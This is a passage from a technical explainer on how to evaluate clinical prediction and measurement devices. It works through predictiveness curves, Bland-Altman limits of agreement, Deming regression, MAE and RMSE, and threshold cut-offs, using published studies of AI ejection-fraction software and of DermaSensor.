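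It also ignores differences between patients on the same side of the average. Merging the invented study's two lower groups and its two upper groups leaves total gain unchanged, although the doctor can no longer tell a 35% risk from a 67% risk. Explained variation, which squares the distances from the flat line, does detect the loss:

$$R^2 = \frac{1}{\pi(1-\pi)}\int_0^1 \left(R(v) - \pi\right)^2 dv$$

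It falls from 0.32 to 0.26 after the merger. Gleiss found the same pattern in 578 hospital patients with COVID-19, of whom 14.7% died in hospital after the fourth day. Replacing each patient's age with "under 71" or "71 and over" hardly changed standardised total gain (0.53 before, 0.54 after), but explained variation fell from 0.23 to 0.16.

In the same patients, a set of laboratory results had the same standardised total gain as age but a higher explained variation, 0.30. Age gave 64% of patients a below-average risk, and their risk was on average 70% lower than the overall rate. With the laboratory results, the risk of the below-average group was not as far below the overall rate, but the high-risk group was smaller and had a higher risk of death. A doctor choosing patients for closer monitoring might therefore prefer the laboratory results, even though the total gain is the same for both.

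### Prevalence and case-control studies

Prevalence affects both the heights and the widths of the steps. If the invented device had the same likelihood ratios at a clinic where 5% of patients are ill, its curve would show a risk of 0.5% for 48% of patients, 2.6% for 29%, 10% for 15% and just under 30% for the top 8%. No patient would reach the 30% treatment threshold, so the device would never lead to treatment. But the share of patients between the two thresholds would fall from 27% to 23%, so the device would look slightly better if judged by how many patients get a clear recommendation.

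This dependence is a problem in case-control studies, in which researchers recruit ill and healthy people separately and choose how many of each to include. If a team tested the invented device on 400 ill and 400 healthy people, the very high group would contain 28% of the sample and 89% of that group would be ill, but neither figure would apply to a clinic.

Huang and Pepe (2008), in *Semiparametric and nonparametric methods for evaluating risk prediction markers in case-control studies*, show how to recover the curve with an estimate of prevalence from outside the sample. The analyst corrects the risks with the same adjustment to the odds as in prevalence scaling. The analyst then rebuilds the population by weighting the two samples:

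$$F(y) = \pi F_D(y) + (1 - \pi) F_{\bar D}(y)$$

where $F_D$ and $F_{\bar D}$ are the distributions of the marker in ill and healthy people. With a prevalence of 20%, the very high group's share becomes 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 6.25% = 15%, and its risk returns to 67%.

The outside estimate has a large influence on the result. Huang and Pepe drew 250 men with prostate cancer of any grade and 250 without it from the same trial, where the prevalence was 21.9%. They compared PSA with PSA velocity, the rate at which a man's PSA changes, and repeated the analysis with a prevalence about a quarter lower and a quarter higher:

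| Assumed prevalence | PSA: risk below 10% | PSA: risk above 30% | PSA velocity: risk above 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.5% | 31% | 12.5% | 2.9% |
| 21.9% | 19% | 24% | 13% |
| 27.4% | 10% | 39% | 37% |

(Their text gives the highest prevalence as both 26.3% and 27.4%, but only 27.4% is 25% above 21.9%.) PSA had the steeper curve at every prevalence, but its advantage in finding high-risk men was highly significant at the lowest prevalence and almost gone at the highest. A company that takes its prevalence from the literature should therefore show how the curve changes over a plausible range of prevalences. If the company estimates prevalence from a sample, the confidence intervals should also account for the sampling error in that estimate.

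Estimates also depend on the assumed shape of the risk model. Huang and Pepe assumed a smooth logistic relationship between PSA and risk, and estimated that 24% of the men had a risk above 30% (95% interval 19% to 30%). When they assumed only that risk never falls as PSA rises, the estimate was 30% (95% interval 14% to 45%). The second method is safer if the logistic shape is wrong, but it needs far more patients to be as precise.

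Researchers can also start from the ROC curve. At a false positive rate of $t$, the slope of the ROC curve is the likelihood ratio, so Bayes' theorem gives the corresponding point on the predictiveness curve:

$$R(v) = \frac{\pi\,\text{ROC}'(t)}{\pi\,\text{ROC}'(t) + 1 - \pi}, \qquad v = 1 - \pi\,\text{ROC}(t) - (1-\pi)\,t$$

*A parametric ROC model-based approach for evaluating the predictiveness of continuous markers* (Huang and Pepe, 2009) uses the link between ROC and predictiveness curves to combine data from populations with similar ROC curves but different prevalences. A company could similarly use one ROC curve to draw a predictiveness curve for each type of clinic where it plans to sell a device, if the likelihood ratios are the same there.

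### When the predicted risks are wrong

Analysts usually draw the curve from a model's predicted risks, without using the patients' diagnoses. Casalicchio, Bischl and colleagues (2015) consider this the curve's central weakness in *The Residual-based Predictiveness Curve*. Suppose 20% of patients are ill, and a program gives a random 20% of patients a risk of 100% and everyone else a risk of 0%. The program has the same curve as a perfect marker and the highest possible total gain, but it finds only about one in five of the ill patients.

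Testing the program on new patients wouldn't expose it, because the curve would look the same. Casalicchio and colleagues point out that this also applies to overfitted models when the new patients have similar characteristics to the old ones. The area under the curve can show that the average prediction is wrong, but nothing more about calibration. The usual advice is to compare only well-calibrated models. Casalicchio and colleagues object that the Hosmer-Lemeshow test often fails to detect poor calibration. They propose plotting each patient's outcome minus the predicted risk, in order of size, so that the plot includes the diagnoses.

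A simpler safeguard is to draw the steps from observed rates. *Development and validation of a simple clinical prediction model for post-stroke seizures* gives the necessary counts for critically ill patients. In its validation set of 1,976 patients, the model put 27% in a low-risk group, where 2.6% had seizures, and 17% in a high-risk group, where 16.7% did. The other 56% had a rate of 7.1%, almost the same as the overall rate of 7.5%, so the model told doctors very little about these patients beyond the average.

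### How often researchers use it

Predictiveness curves appear to be much less common than decision curves, though the evidence is indirect. Chen and colleagues recommend decision curves for risk scores in general and mention predictiveness curves only for biomarkers. *CT-based radiomics-clinical model for risk assessment of parenteral nutrition-associated hepatic steatosis*, which tests models for detecting a liver complication of intravenous feeding, reports the common combination of ROC, calibration and decision curves. Even decision curves have seen limited adoption in machine learning, according to *Explainable machine learning for predicting ICU mortality in myocardial infarction patients*.

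One reason may be that other displays show the same information. Pepe and colleagues consider a histogram of predicted risks essentially equivalent, but prefer the curve because the analyst doesn't have to choose intervals and it shows directly how many people exceed a threshold. *A Unifying Framework for Evaluating the Predictive Power of Genetic Variants* uses the curve to show how many more people would exceed a risk threshold if a model included additional genetic variants.

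Some studies report the curve's content without drawing it. *A nomogram based on baseline predictors for Graves' disease relapse* divides 188 test patients into quarters by their predicted risk that an overactive thyroid will return after they stop medication. From the lowest-risk quarter to the highest, the observed relapse rates were 23%, 43%, 77% and 98%, compared with 60% overall. Relapse is therefore nearly certain for a patient in the top quarter, but close to even odds for one in the second.

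## Continuous output: Bland-Altman analysis, Deming regression and average error

Unlike a risk score, a continuous output such as an estimated ejection fraction (the share of blood the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat) has a measurable error for every patient. It is hard to summarise hundreds of these errors without hiding the ones large enough to change treatment.

### Correlation is not agreement

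The most familiar summary is the correlation coefficient, $r$, which measures how closely the points on a scatter plot follow a straight line. It equals 1 if they lie exactly on any upward-sloping line. Suppose a device gives these estimates for five patients:

| Reference ejection fraction | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device's estimate | 45% | 50% | 55% | 60% | 65% |
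| Error in points | +15 | +10 | +5 | 0 | −5 |

The correlation is 1, because every estimate is 30 plus half the reference value. But the patient with the weakest heart has a reference value of 30% and gets an estimate of 45%, so a doctor who treats patients below 40% would leave that patient untreated.

Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, raised this objection when correlation was already the usual method. They also pointed out that $r$ depends on who takes part in the study. If the reference is exact and the device's errors are unrelated to the true values, then

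$$r = \frac{\sigma_T}{\sqrt{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}}$$

where $\sigma_T$ is the standard deviation of the true values and $\sigma_E$ that of the errors. A device whose errors have a standard deviation of 6 points would have a correlation of 0.89 among patients whose ejection fractions vary with a standard deviation of 12 points, and 0.64 among patients who vary by only 5. Its errors are the same size in both groups. A company can therefore raise $r$ by recruiting a few patients with very weak hearts.

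Imaging studies often report the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) instead. Unlike $r$, one version of the ICC falls if a device consistently reads too high. But the ICC also rises when patients' values are more spread out, so it has the same weakness as $r$ when researchers compare studies.

### Bland-Altman analysis step by step

Bland and Altman proposed looking at the differences themselves. Their example compares two instruments for measuring peak flow, the fastest rate at which a person can breathe out. Bland tested 17 colleagues and relatives with a large meter and a mini meter. These four people show the arithmetic, in litres per minute:

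| Person | Large meter | Mini meter | Large minus mini | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 494 | 512 | −18 | 503 |
| 7 | 413 | 364 | 49 | 388.5 |
| 15 | 178 | 259 | −81 | 218.5 |
| 16 | 423 | 350 | 73 | 386.5 |

The analyst plots each person's difference on the vertical axis against the mean of the two readings on the horizontal axis. The average difference, $\bar d$, is the bias, which is −2.1 l/min for all 17 people. The standard deviation of the differences, $s$, is 38.8 l/min. The limits of agreement are

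$$\bar d \pm 1.96\,s$$

If the differences follow a bell curve, about 95% of them should fall between these limits. The peak flows themselves don't have to follow one. Here the limits are −78 and 74 l/min, and 16 of the 17 differences lie between them. (Bland and Altman rounded 1.96 up to 2, which gives −80 and 76.)

The correlation between the two meters is 0.94 and the bias is close to zero, yet the mini meter can read almost 80 l/min above the large one or about 75 below it. Bland and Altman considered differences this large unacceptable for clinical use. Their text reverses the two directions. This mistake is easy to make, so a study should always state which method it subtracted from which.

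The horizontal axis shows the mean because plotting the differences against either reading alone creates a false pattern. If chance pushes a large-meter reading up, it increases the difference and also moves the point to the right, so the points slope upwards even when the meters are equally good. With the mean on the axis, the covariance is

$$\text{Cov}\left(A - B,\ \frac{A+B}{2}\right) = \frac{\text{Var}(A) - \text{Var}(B)}{2}$$

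where $A$ and $B$ are the two readings. This is zero when both methods have the same variance, so a slope in the plot means that one method spreads people out more than the other does.

The limits are estimates, so they need confidence intervals. The standard error of the bias is $s/\sqrt{n}$, or 9.4 l/min for these 17 people. The standard error of each limit is about $\sqrt{3s^2/n}$, or 16.3 l/min. It is larger because a limit depends on the estimated standard deviation as well as the bias. The 95% interval runs from −114 to −45 l/min for the lower limit and from 41 to 110 l/min for the upper. Even at the most favourable ends of these intervals, the meters could differ by more than 40 l/min.

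A constant bias is the easiest error to correct, because the company can subtract it. *Fully automated deep learning MAPSE* tests software that measures how far the ring around the heart's mitral valve moves with each beat. In the paper's main dataset, the software's readings differed from manual ones by 2.9 mm on average, with limits of agreement of −0.2 and 5.9 mm. Subtracting this bias would bring most readings within about 3 mm of the manual ones. But on images from an older scanner the bias was 4.0 mm, so the same correction would leave a bias of about 1 mm.

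### Errors that change with the size of the measurement

A single pair of limits is suitable only if the bias and the spread are the same for small and large values, and often they aren't. Bland and Altman show data on how fast the heart muscle shortens, measured from two ultrasound views. The differences between the two measurements grow with the speed, so limits calculated from all patients would be too wide at low speeds and too narrow at high speeds.

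If the errors are roughly proportional to the value, the analyst can analyse the logarithms of both measurements instead. The difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so converting the limits back gives ratios. For the heart-muscle data, the limits on the log scale are −0.098 and 0.106, which become 0.80 and 1.27. In about 95% of patients, one view therefore gives between 0.80 and 1.27 times the result of the other. Bland and Altman advise against other transformations because their limits are hard to interpret once converted back.

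Logarithms don't help with AI estimates of ejection fraction, for which the errors can be largest at low values. Kabra, Al-Kindi and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Algorithmic Guardrails for Echocardiography AI*, tested two published models, EchoNet and PanEcho, on ultrasound videos of 1,208 patients at a Boston hospital that had not supplied training data for either. They fitted one line to the differences and another to the size of the scatter around that line. With $m$ for the mean of the model's and the reference value, EchoNet's lines were

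$$\text{bias} = 18.47 - 0.33\,m, \qquad \text{average scatter} = 12.83 - 0.12\,m$$

The distance from the bias to each limit of agreement is about 2.46 times the average scatter, because the limits lie 1.96 standard deviations from the bias and the average absolute deviation in a normal distribution is about 0.80 standard deviations. For patients with a mean of 60%, EchoNet read about 1 point too low, with limits of roughly −15 and 13. For patients with a mean of 35%, it read about 7 points too high, with limits of roughly −14 and 28. EchoNet was least reliable for the patients whose treatment depends most on the result. PanEcho had nearly the same slope.

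A noisy reference can also tilt the plot this way, because noise increases the reference's variance. But noise probably explains only a small part of this slope. The reference values had a standard deviation of about 13 points. If reading errors with a standard deviation of 5 points were part of that spread, the slope would be −0.08 even for a perfect model, about a quarter of what Kabra and colleagues found.

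### How close is close enough

The analysis shows how far apart two methods can be, but doctors have to decide how much disagreement is tolerable. Bland and Altman suggest that a difference of 10 l/min between peak flow meters wouldn't affect treatment, but a difference of 100 l/min probably would. They advise deciding on the acceptable difference before the study, which also helps in choosing the sample size. A team that sees the results first can easily persuade itself that the limits it found are acceptable.

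A significance test of the average difference between two devices does not show whether one can replace the other. In another of Bland and Altman's examples, a new oxygen monitor differed from an established one by 0.42 percentage points on average. The difference was statistically significant, with a confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.70. But the limits of agreement were −2.0 and 2.8 points, close enough for the new monitor to replace the old one.

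*Artificial Intelligence for Automated Continuous Quantification of Left Ventricular Ejection Fraction* (Dembi, Patankar and colleagues, 2026) used a criterion of ±10 points for limits of agreement. Treatment thresholds are about 10 points apart, and repeat measurements by experienced readers typically agree within about that range. Of the 66 reviewed studies that reported limits of agreement, only 10 met the criterion. Dembi and colleagues counted any limits up to 20 points apart as meeting it, so a device with limits of −5 and 15 would also have passed.

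A company could turn this into a performance goal by requiring the outer confidence limits of both limits of agreement to lie within ±10 points. If a device has no bias and its differences have a standard deviation of 4.5 points, its limits of agreement are ±8.8, and a study would need roughly 170 patients to meet the goal. If the standard deviation is 5.3 points, the limits of agreement themselves are beyond ±10, so a larger study won't help the device meet the goal.

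### Repeatability and reproducibility

Two methods can't agree closely if repeated measurements by one of them vary widely. Repeatability is how closely repeated measurements agree under the same conditions, for example when one operator measures a patient twice with one machine. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when specified conditions change, such as the operator or the machine. FDA recommends summarising both with a standard deviation and a coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean.

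Suppose ejection fraction measurements from repeat scans by one operator on one machine have a standard deviation of 3 points (the repeatability standard deviation), and differences between operators and machines add a component with a standard deviation of 4. Variances add, so the reproducibility standard deviation is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$ points. Two scans of an unchanged heart will differ by up to $1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times 3 = 8.3$ points in 95% of cases with the same operator and machine, and by up to 13.9 points if both change. Doctors monitoring cancer patients look for a 10-point fall in ejection fraction as a sign of heart damage from treatment. In this example, they could distinguish such a fall from noise only if the same operator did both scans on the same machine.

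Software usually gives the same answer each time it analyses the same file, so a useful repeat requires a new scan. FDA accepts that this isn't possible for some devices, for instance because each measurement exposes the patient to radiation or because the quantity changes from moment to moment. Where repeats are feasible, they take fairly little work because nobody has to establish the true value. Even so, few researchers seem to have done them for AI ejection fractions. *Reproducibility of echocardiographic measurements of left ventricular systolic function* found ten studies with an ICC for ejection fraction, and only one of them gave a figure for AI.

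Bland took a second reading with each meter, so the peak flow data also show repeatability. The differences between first and second readings had a standard deviation of 21.6 l/min for the large meter and 28.2 l/min for the mini meter. One person's two mini-meter readings, 364 and 460 l/min, account for more than two thirds of the sum of squares used to calculate the mini meter's standard deviation, which would be about 16 l/min without that person. Bland and Altman suspected a technical fault but kept the readings in.

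The difference between two readings from the same meter contains two errors, so dividing the standard deviation of such differences by $\sqrt{2}$ gives the error of a single reading, about 15 l/min for the large meter and 20 l/min for the mini. With these errors alone, the differences between single readings from the two meters would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{15^2 + 20^2} = 25$ l/min. The observed standard deviation was 38.8 l/min, so the difference between the meters must also vary from person to person in a way that repeating the test doesn't average out.

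Averaging two readings per meter reduces the standard deviation of the differences to 33.2 l/min. This figure is right for a clinic that always averages two readings, but too small for one that takes a single reading. Bland and Altman restore the missing error with

$$s_c = \sqrt{s_D^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}s_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}s_2^2}$$

where $s_D$ is the standard deviation of the differences between averages, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are those between repeat readings. The result, 37.7 l/min, is close to the 38.8 from single readings. Developers of ultrasound software face the same choice, since some programs average several heartbeats or recordings.

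### What human readers can show about a device

The reference for an AI ejection fraction is usually a human reading of an ultrasound, and readers disagree. *Assessment of left ventricular ejection fraction in patients eligible for ICD therapy* studied candidates for an implanted defibrillator (ICD) and found that the differences between two readers' ultrasound results had a standard deviation of 6.7 points. If both readers were equally accurate, each reader's error had a standard deviation of about 4.7 points. Compared with one of these readers, a perfect device would have limits of agreement of about ±9.3 points, and a device exactly as accurate as the readers would have limits of about ±13 points.

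The median width in Dembi and colleagues' review was 26 points, or about ±13. By this comparison, a typical AI model disagrees with its reference about as much as two readers disagree with each other, but it does worse than experienced readers, for whom Dembi and colleagues cite ±10 points. These figures come from different patients, so to find out whether a device matches readers, the study team has to give the same scans to the device and to at least two readers.

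Campbell, Petrie and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence fully automated analysis of handheld echocardiography in real-world patients*, did this in Glasgow with a commercial program, Us2.ai. They used the individual equivalence coefficient:

$$\text{IEC} = \frac{Q_{TR} - Q_{RR}}{Q_{RR}/2}$$

$Q_{TR}$ is the mean squared difference between the device and each of two readers, and $Q_{RR}$ is the mean squared difference between the readers. A negative coefficient means that the device was closer to the readers than they were to each other. For ejection fractions from a handheld scanner, the coefficient was −0.40 (95% interval −0.60 to −0.16), so $Q_{TR}$ was 20% smaller than $Q_{RR}$. *Reinventing the echocardiography workflow* reports a similar result for 23 heart measurements in 602 scans.

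A company can make closer agreement possible by using the average of several readers as the reference. With three readers like those in the defibrillator study, the error of the average would be about 2.7 points, and a perfect device would have limits of agreement of about ±5.4 points. Averaging reduces only errors that differ between readers, so it won't correct the error if a blurred image misleads all three in the same direction.

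### Deming regression

Regression describes how a device's estimate changes as the true value rises, which makes it useful for finding a bias that varies with the value. Ordinary regression chooses the line with the smallest squared vertical distances from the points, which assumes that the reference on the horizontal axis has no error. If the reference does have error, the expected slope is

$$\beta \times \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_x^2}$$

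where $\beta$ is the true slope, $\sigma_T$ the standard deviation of the true values and $\sigma_x$ that of the reference's errors. With true ejection fractions that vary by 12 points and reading errors of 5 points, even a perfect device would have a slope of 0.85 instead of 1. This happens because the patients with the lowest reference readings include some whose readings were low by chance. Their hearts are stronger than the reference suggests, and a good device gives them higher values. A developer who "corrected" the device to bring the slope up to 1 would make it worse.

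Deming regression allows for error in both measurements. It needs the ratio of their error variances, $\delta$, which is the device's error variance divided by the reference's. If $S_{xx}$ and $S_{yy}$ are the sums of squared deviations from the mean for the reference and the device, and $S_{xy}$ is the sum of the products of those deviations, then

$$b = \frac{S_{yy} - \delta S_{xx} + \sqrt{(S_{yy} - \delta S_{xx})^2 + 4\delta S_{xy}^2}}{2S_{xy}}, \qquad a = \bar y - b\,\bar x$$

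When $\delta$ is 1, the method minimises the sum of the squared perpendicular distances from the points to the line. As $\delta$ grows large, meaning that nearly all the error is in the device, the result approaches ordinary regression.

The repeat readings give a ratio for the peak flow meters, with the mini meter as the device: $(28.2/21.6)^2$, or about 1.7. The table compares the resulting line with three others:

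| Method | Slope | Intercept (l/min) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression of mini on large | 0.92 | 39 |
| Ordinary regression of large on mini, rearranged | 1.03 | −12 |
| Deming regression, ratio of 1 | 0.97 | 15 |
| Deming regression, ratio of 1.7 | 0.96 | 22 |

With ordinary regression, whether the mini meter appears to compress or stretch the range depends on which axis it is plotted on. Deming regression gives the same line when the axes are swapped and the ratio is inverted.

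A slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 means no systematic difference. If the slope is 1 but the intercept is not 0, the device is off by the same amount for everyone. If the slope is not 1, the error changes with the value, so the analyst has to interpret the slope and intercept together. On the line fitted here, which has an intercept of 22, the mini meter reads about 13 l/min too high for a person whose true flow is 200 l/min, is right at about 500, and reads too low above that, so the intercept alone doesn't give the meter's error. Even that pattern may be due to chance in this study, because the standard error of the slope is about 0.09.

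FDA's draft lists Deming regression without mentioning the variance ratio, so a company that uses the method should say where its ratio came from. Deming regression also can't replace the limits of agreement, because the line describes only the average relationship. A device could have a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 and still miss by 20 points in either direction. Bland and Altman rejected regression altogether as a measure of agreement. They were right when it comes to judging how far off one patient's result could be, but their position seems too strict for examining how the bias varies.

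### Mean absolute error and root mean squared error

Developers of AI models more often report an average error. The mean absolute error (MAE) ignores the sign of each error and averages the sizes. The root mean squared error (RMSE) squares the errors, averages them and takes the square root:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|y_i - x_i|, \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - x_i)^2}$$

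Here $y_i$ is the device's estimate and $x_i$ the reference value. Suppose one device is off by 4 points in each of ten patients, and another is off by 2 points in nine patients and by 22 in the tenth. Both have an MAE of 4, but the RMSE is 4 for the first device and 7.2 for the second, because squaring gives the 22-point error more weight. An RMSE much larger than the MAE suggests that a few patients have very large errors.

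Neither measure shows direction. A device that always reads 4 points too high has the same MAE and RMSE as one that is 4 points too high in half of patients and 4 too low in the rest. Subtracting 4 would make the first device perfect and do nothing for the second. The RMSE combines bias and spread,

$$\text{RMSE}^2 = \bar d^2 + \frac{n-1}{n}s^2$$

so a reader who knows the bias can separate them.

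An average can also obscure large errors in a group of patients. EchoNet read too high in weak hearts, which its MAE of 6.6 points in the Boston test doesn't show. When the operator had used a contrast agent to make the heart easier to see, the MAE was 14.8 points and the RMSE 20.0. EchoNet gave most of these videos a value between 50% and 70%, regardless of the reference value.

If the errors are normally distributed with no bias, the MAE is 0.80 standard deviations, so the full width of the limits of agreement should be about 4.9 times the MAE. Dembi and colleagues found a median ratio of 4.93 in the 27 studies that reported both. So when a paper reports only an MAE, multiplying it by 2.5 gives a rough estimate of the distance from the mean difference to each limit.

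This makes many published averages less reassuring. *EchoRisk* (2026), a public benchmark for estimating ejection fraction in cancer patients, ranks models by MAE. It classes errors of up to 5 points as clinically acceptable and errors above 10 as ones that may alter treatment. If its errors were bell-shaped, a model with an MAE of 5 would miss by more than 5 points in about 42% of patients and by more than 10 in about 11%.

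### An AI ejection fraction from South Korea

Sun, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Fully automated artificial intelligence–based echocardiographic analysis substantially reduces workflow time*, report nearly all of these measures for one program, SONIX Health. They tested it on 40 ultrasound examinations done at a hospital in Seongnam, South Korea, in November and December 2025. An experienced cardiologist who couldn't see the program's results set the reference values after reviewing each scan and its original report and remeasuring where necessary. A sonographer with six years of experience also measured every scan independently.

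| Compared with the cardiologist | AI program | Sonographer |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.00 points | 2.95 points |
| Standard deviation of differences | 5.29 | 5.29 |
| Limits of agreement | −10.4 to 10.4 | −7.4 to 13.3 |
| Mean absolute error | 3.53 | 4.67 |
| Root mean squared error | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| ICC | 0.90 | 0.88 |

The sonographer's limits and both RMSEs were calculated from the published figures. The program had a lower average error than the sonographer. But the differences had the same spread for both, so the sonographer's larger average error comes from reading about 3 points too high, which training or a simple correction might fix.

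The program's errors did not follow a bell curve. Half of them were smaller than 2.5 points, whereas on a bell curve with the same standard deviation, half would be smaller than about 3.6 points. The program was very close on most scans and far off on a few. With only 40 scans, the confidence intervals for the limits of agreement are also wide, from about 7 to 13 points above zero for the upper limit and the same distance below zero for the lower limit.

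The formal test was much easier to pass than a test of the limits of agreement. Sun and colleagues set a margin of 3 points in advance, and the program passed because the upper confidence limit of its average difference was 1.41. The margin did not restrict the size of errors in individual patients, so a program whose errors had a standard deviation of 20 points could pass in a study of 1,000 scans if those errors averaged about zero. Because the test checked only the upper side, a program that read 10 points too low on average would also have passed.

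The sample was not typical of a clinic either. The researchers picked scans to cover a wide range of hearts and image quality, but they required a full set of views and left out scans the cardiologist couldn't measure. Only three patients had an ejection fraction below 35%. The paper's author affiliations include Ontact Health, which developed the program.

Larger studies have found wider limits of agreement. *Dual-flow convolutional neural network for automatic measurement of left ventricular ejection fraction* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a bias of 0.9 points, limits of −10.9 and 12.7 and an MAE of 3.9 in 100 patients from the hospital where the team developed its model. *A deep learning-based pipeline for large-scale echocardiography data curation and measurements* (Hu, Olaisen and colleagues, 2025) reports a bias of −1.8 points and a standard deviation of 7.6, which gives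 limits of about −17 and 13, in scans from Norwegian hospital patients and healthy volunteers. In Dembi and colleagues' review, the median size of the bias was 1.5 points and the median MAE was 4.9.

### Patients near a treatment cut-off

An error matters most when it moves a patient across a threshold. Take a cut-off of 40% and a device with no bias and bell-shaped errors. The chance that its estimate falls on the other side of the cut-off from the reference depends on how close the reference value is:

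| Reference ejection fraction | Standard deviation 5.3 (SONIX Health study) | Standard deviation 6.6 (median width in the review) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% or 50% | 3% | 7% |
| 35% or 45% | 17% | 23% |
| 37% or 43% | 29% | 33% |
| 39% or 41% | 43% | 44% |

If 100 patients had reference values spread evenly between 35% and 45%, the device with the smaller errors would put about 32 of them on the opposite side of the cut-off from their reference value. If the values were spread between 30% and 50%, it would do so for about 21. These figures are probably too high for SONIX Health itself, because most of its errors were smaller than they would be under a bell curve. Only a quarter exceeded 4.6 points, so if errors were equally likely in either direction, fewer than one in eight patients with a reference value of 35% would get an estimate above 40%.

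Bias can matter more than spread here. If the device with the smaller errors also read 5 points too high in weak hearts, half of the patients whose true value is 35% would get an estimate above 40%.

The number of reclassified patients depends on how many are near the cut-off. Qin, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Open ultrasound foundation model for robust segmentation and clinical measurement*, describe their model's 6.63% error in ejection fraction as within the variability between observers. The model still misclassified 13% of patients at the threshold for an implanted defibrillator, compared with 18% to 42% for the other models they tested.

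The Glasgow study tested the program in a clinic where most hearts pump normally. Campbell and colleagues checked whether it could find ejection fractions of 40% or less from a handheld scan, using the routine report of a full scan as the reference. Both results were available for 445 of the 867 patients. The published percentages imply that 31 of the 445 had a low ejection fraction, and that the program found 19 of them, missed 12 and wrongly flagged 19 other patients. Its accuracy was 93%, but a program that called every patient normal would have been just as accurate. So a device can agree with human readers better than they agree with each other and still miss more than a third of the patients it is meant to find.

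A different cut-off would probably have helped. At 40%, sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.56, but the program's AUROC of 0.96 is possible only if they added up to at least 1.72 at some other cut-off. A clinic could, for instance, send everyone with an estimate below 45% or 50% for a full scan.

The reference may have been wrong about some of the reclassified patients. In the study of defibrillator candidates, human readers measured more consistently on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) than on ultrasound, and their readings from the two methods disagreed about whether 42 of 152 patients were below the 35% threshold. *Potential clinical impact of cardiovascular magnetic resonance assessment of ejection fraction* looked at 52 such candidates. Of the 22 with an ultrasound value between 25% and 40%, nine fell on the other side of a 30% or 35% threshold when measured by MRI. A company whose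 only reference is one ultrasound reading per patient can count how many patients its device reclassifies, but not how many of them the device got wrong.

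## Devices with several outputs, and outputs outside the four kinds

A cut-off at an ejection fraction of 40% can turn a small measurement error into a wrong answer, and dividing a risk score into groups causes a similar problem. Sepsis ImmunoScore changes its label from medium to high at a score of 30.6, so patients who score 30.5 and 30.7 get different labels, and patients who score 31 and 87 get the same one.

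### What a cut costs

Statisticians object to cut-offs mainly because they discard information. Suppose a score $X$ follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a device reports only whether it is above or below the median, coded $Z = 1$ or $Z = -1$. The correlation between the score and the label is

$$\text{Corr}(X, Z) = \mathbb{E}|X| = \sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$$

If an outcome rises steadily but weakly with the score, its correlation with the label is 80% as strong as its correlation with the score. The sample size needed to detect a weak correlation is inversely proportional to its square, so a study that uses the label needs about 57% more patients than one that uses the score. Using more groups reduces the loss. In the invented study of 1,000 patients, the AUROC is 0.855 with four groups and 0.80 when those are merged into two.

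Chen and colleagues recommend a few risk groups partly because a full score takes more patients to validate. This is consistent with the earlier argument, because detecting a relationship is a different task from checking the risks a device reports. A company whose device displays four groups has to establish only four average risks. The 276 patients in the high group of Sepsis ImmunoScore were enough for a fairly precise average, but showing that a score of 35 and a score of 80 each correspond to a particular risk would take many more.

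Chen and colleagues also think groups are often clearer to use. This is most convincing when the boundaries match decisions. If every doctor would treat at a risk of 10% or more, and the probabilities are right, then a doctor only needs to know whether a patient's risk is at least 10%. Clinical guidelines sometimes supply such thresholds, as Chen and colleagues note. But the company behind Sepsis ImmunoScore chose its top boundary by the share of patients above it, so that boundary may not match any treatment decision. Groups also work badly when doctors have different thresholds or want to follow a patient's trend, which Chen and colleagues accept as a reason to keep a continuous score.

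### DermaSensor's two outputs

A company can avoid choosing between a label and a score by displaying both, but then it must validate two outputs. DermaSensor is a handheld device that shines light on a skin lesion and analyses the reflection at 47 wavelengths. FDA (2024) authorised it to help doctors without training in skin cancer decide whether to refer patients aged 40 and above to a dermatologist. According to Dermatology Times, the device displays either "Investigate Further" or "Monitor". Lesions labelled "Investigate Further" also get a score from 1 to 10, and the company says higher scores correspond to greater risks of malignancy (DermaSensor, 2026).

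The main evidence for the binary result comes from 22 primary care sites, where doctors biopsied 1,579 lesions, of which 224 were malignant. DermaSensor reports a sensitivity of 95.5%, a specificity of 20.7% and an NPV of 96.6%. These figures imply that the device flagged 214 of the 224 cancers, missed 10, and also flagged about 1,075 benign lesions. The PPV was therefore about 17%, barely above the 14% prevalence among the biopsied lesions. A "Monitor" result is much more informative, because it lowers the risk of malignancy to 3.4%.

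For the score, DermaSensor gives the PPV in three ranges. The likelihood ratios below follow from those percentages and the 14% prevalence:

| Result | Malignant | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 3.4% | 0.22 |
| Investigate Further, score 1–3 | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| Investigate Further, score 4–7 | 18.4% | 1.4 |
| Investigate Further, score 8–10 | 39.6% | 4.0 |

A positive result with a score of 1 to 3 is evidence against cancer, since it lowers the odds of cancer by more than half. A doctor whose threshold for referral is a 5% risk should still refer these patients. A doctor with a 10% threshold should not, unless something else about the lesion is worrying, but the binary result alone doesn't show which positive lesions scored 1 to 3.

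The binary metrics do not measure how well the score predicts cancer. If the software gave flagged lesions random scores from 1 to 10, its sensitivity, specificity and NPV would stay the same, but the PPV would be close to 17% in every score range. The PPVs in the table do not show how many cancers the device misses, because missed cancers get no score.

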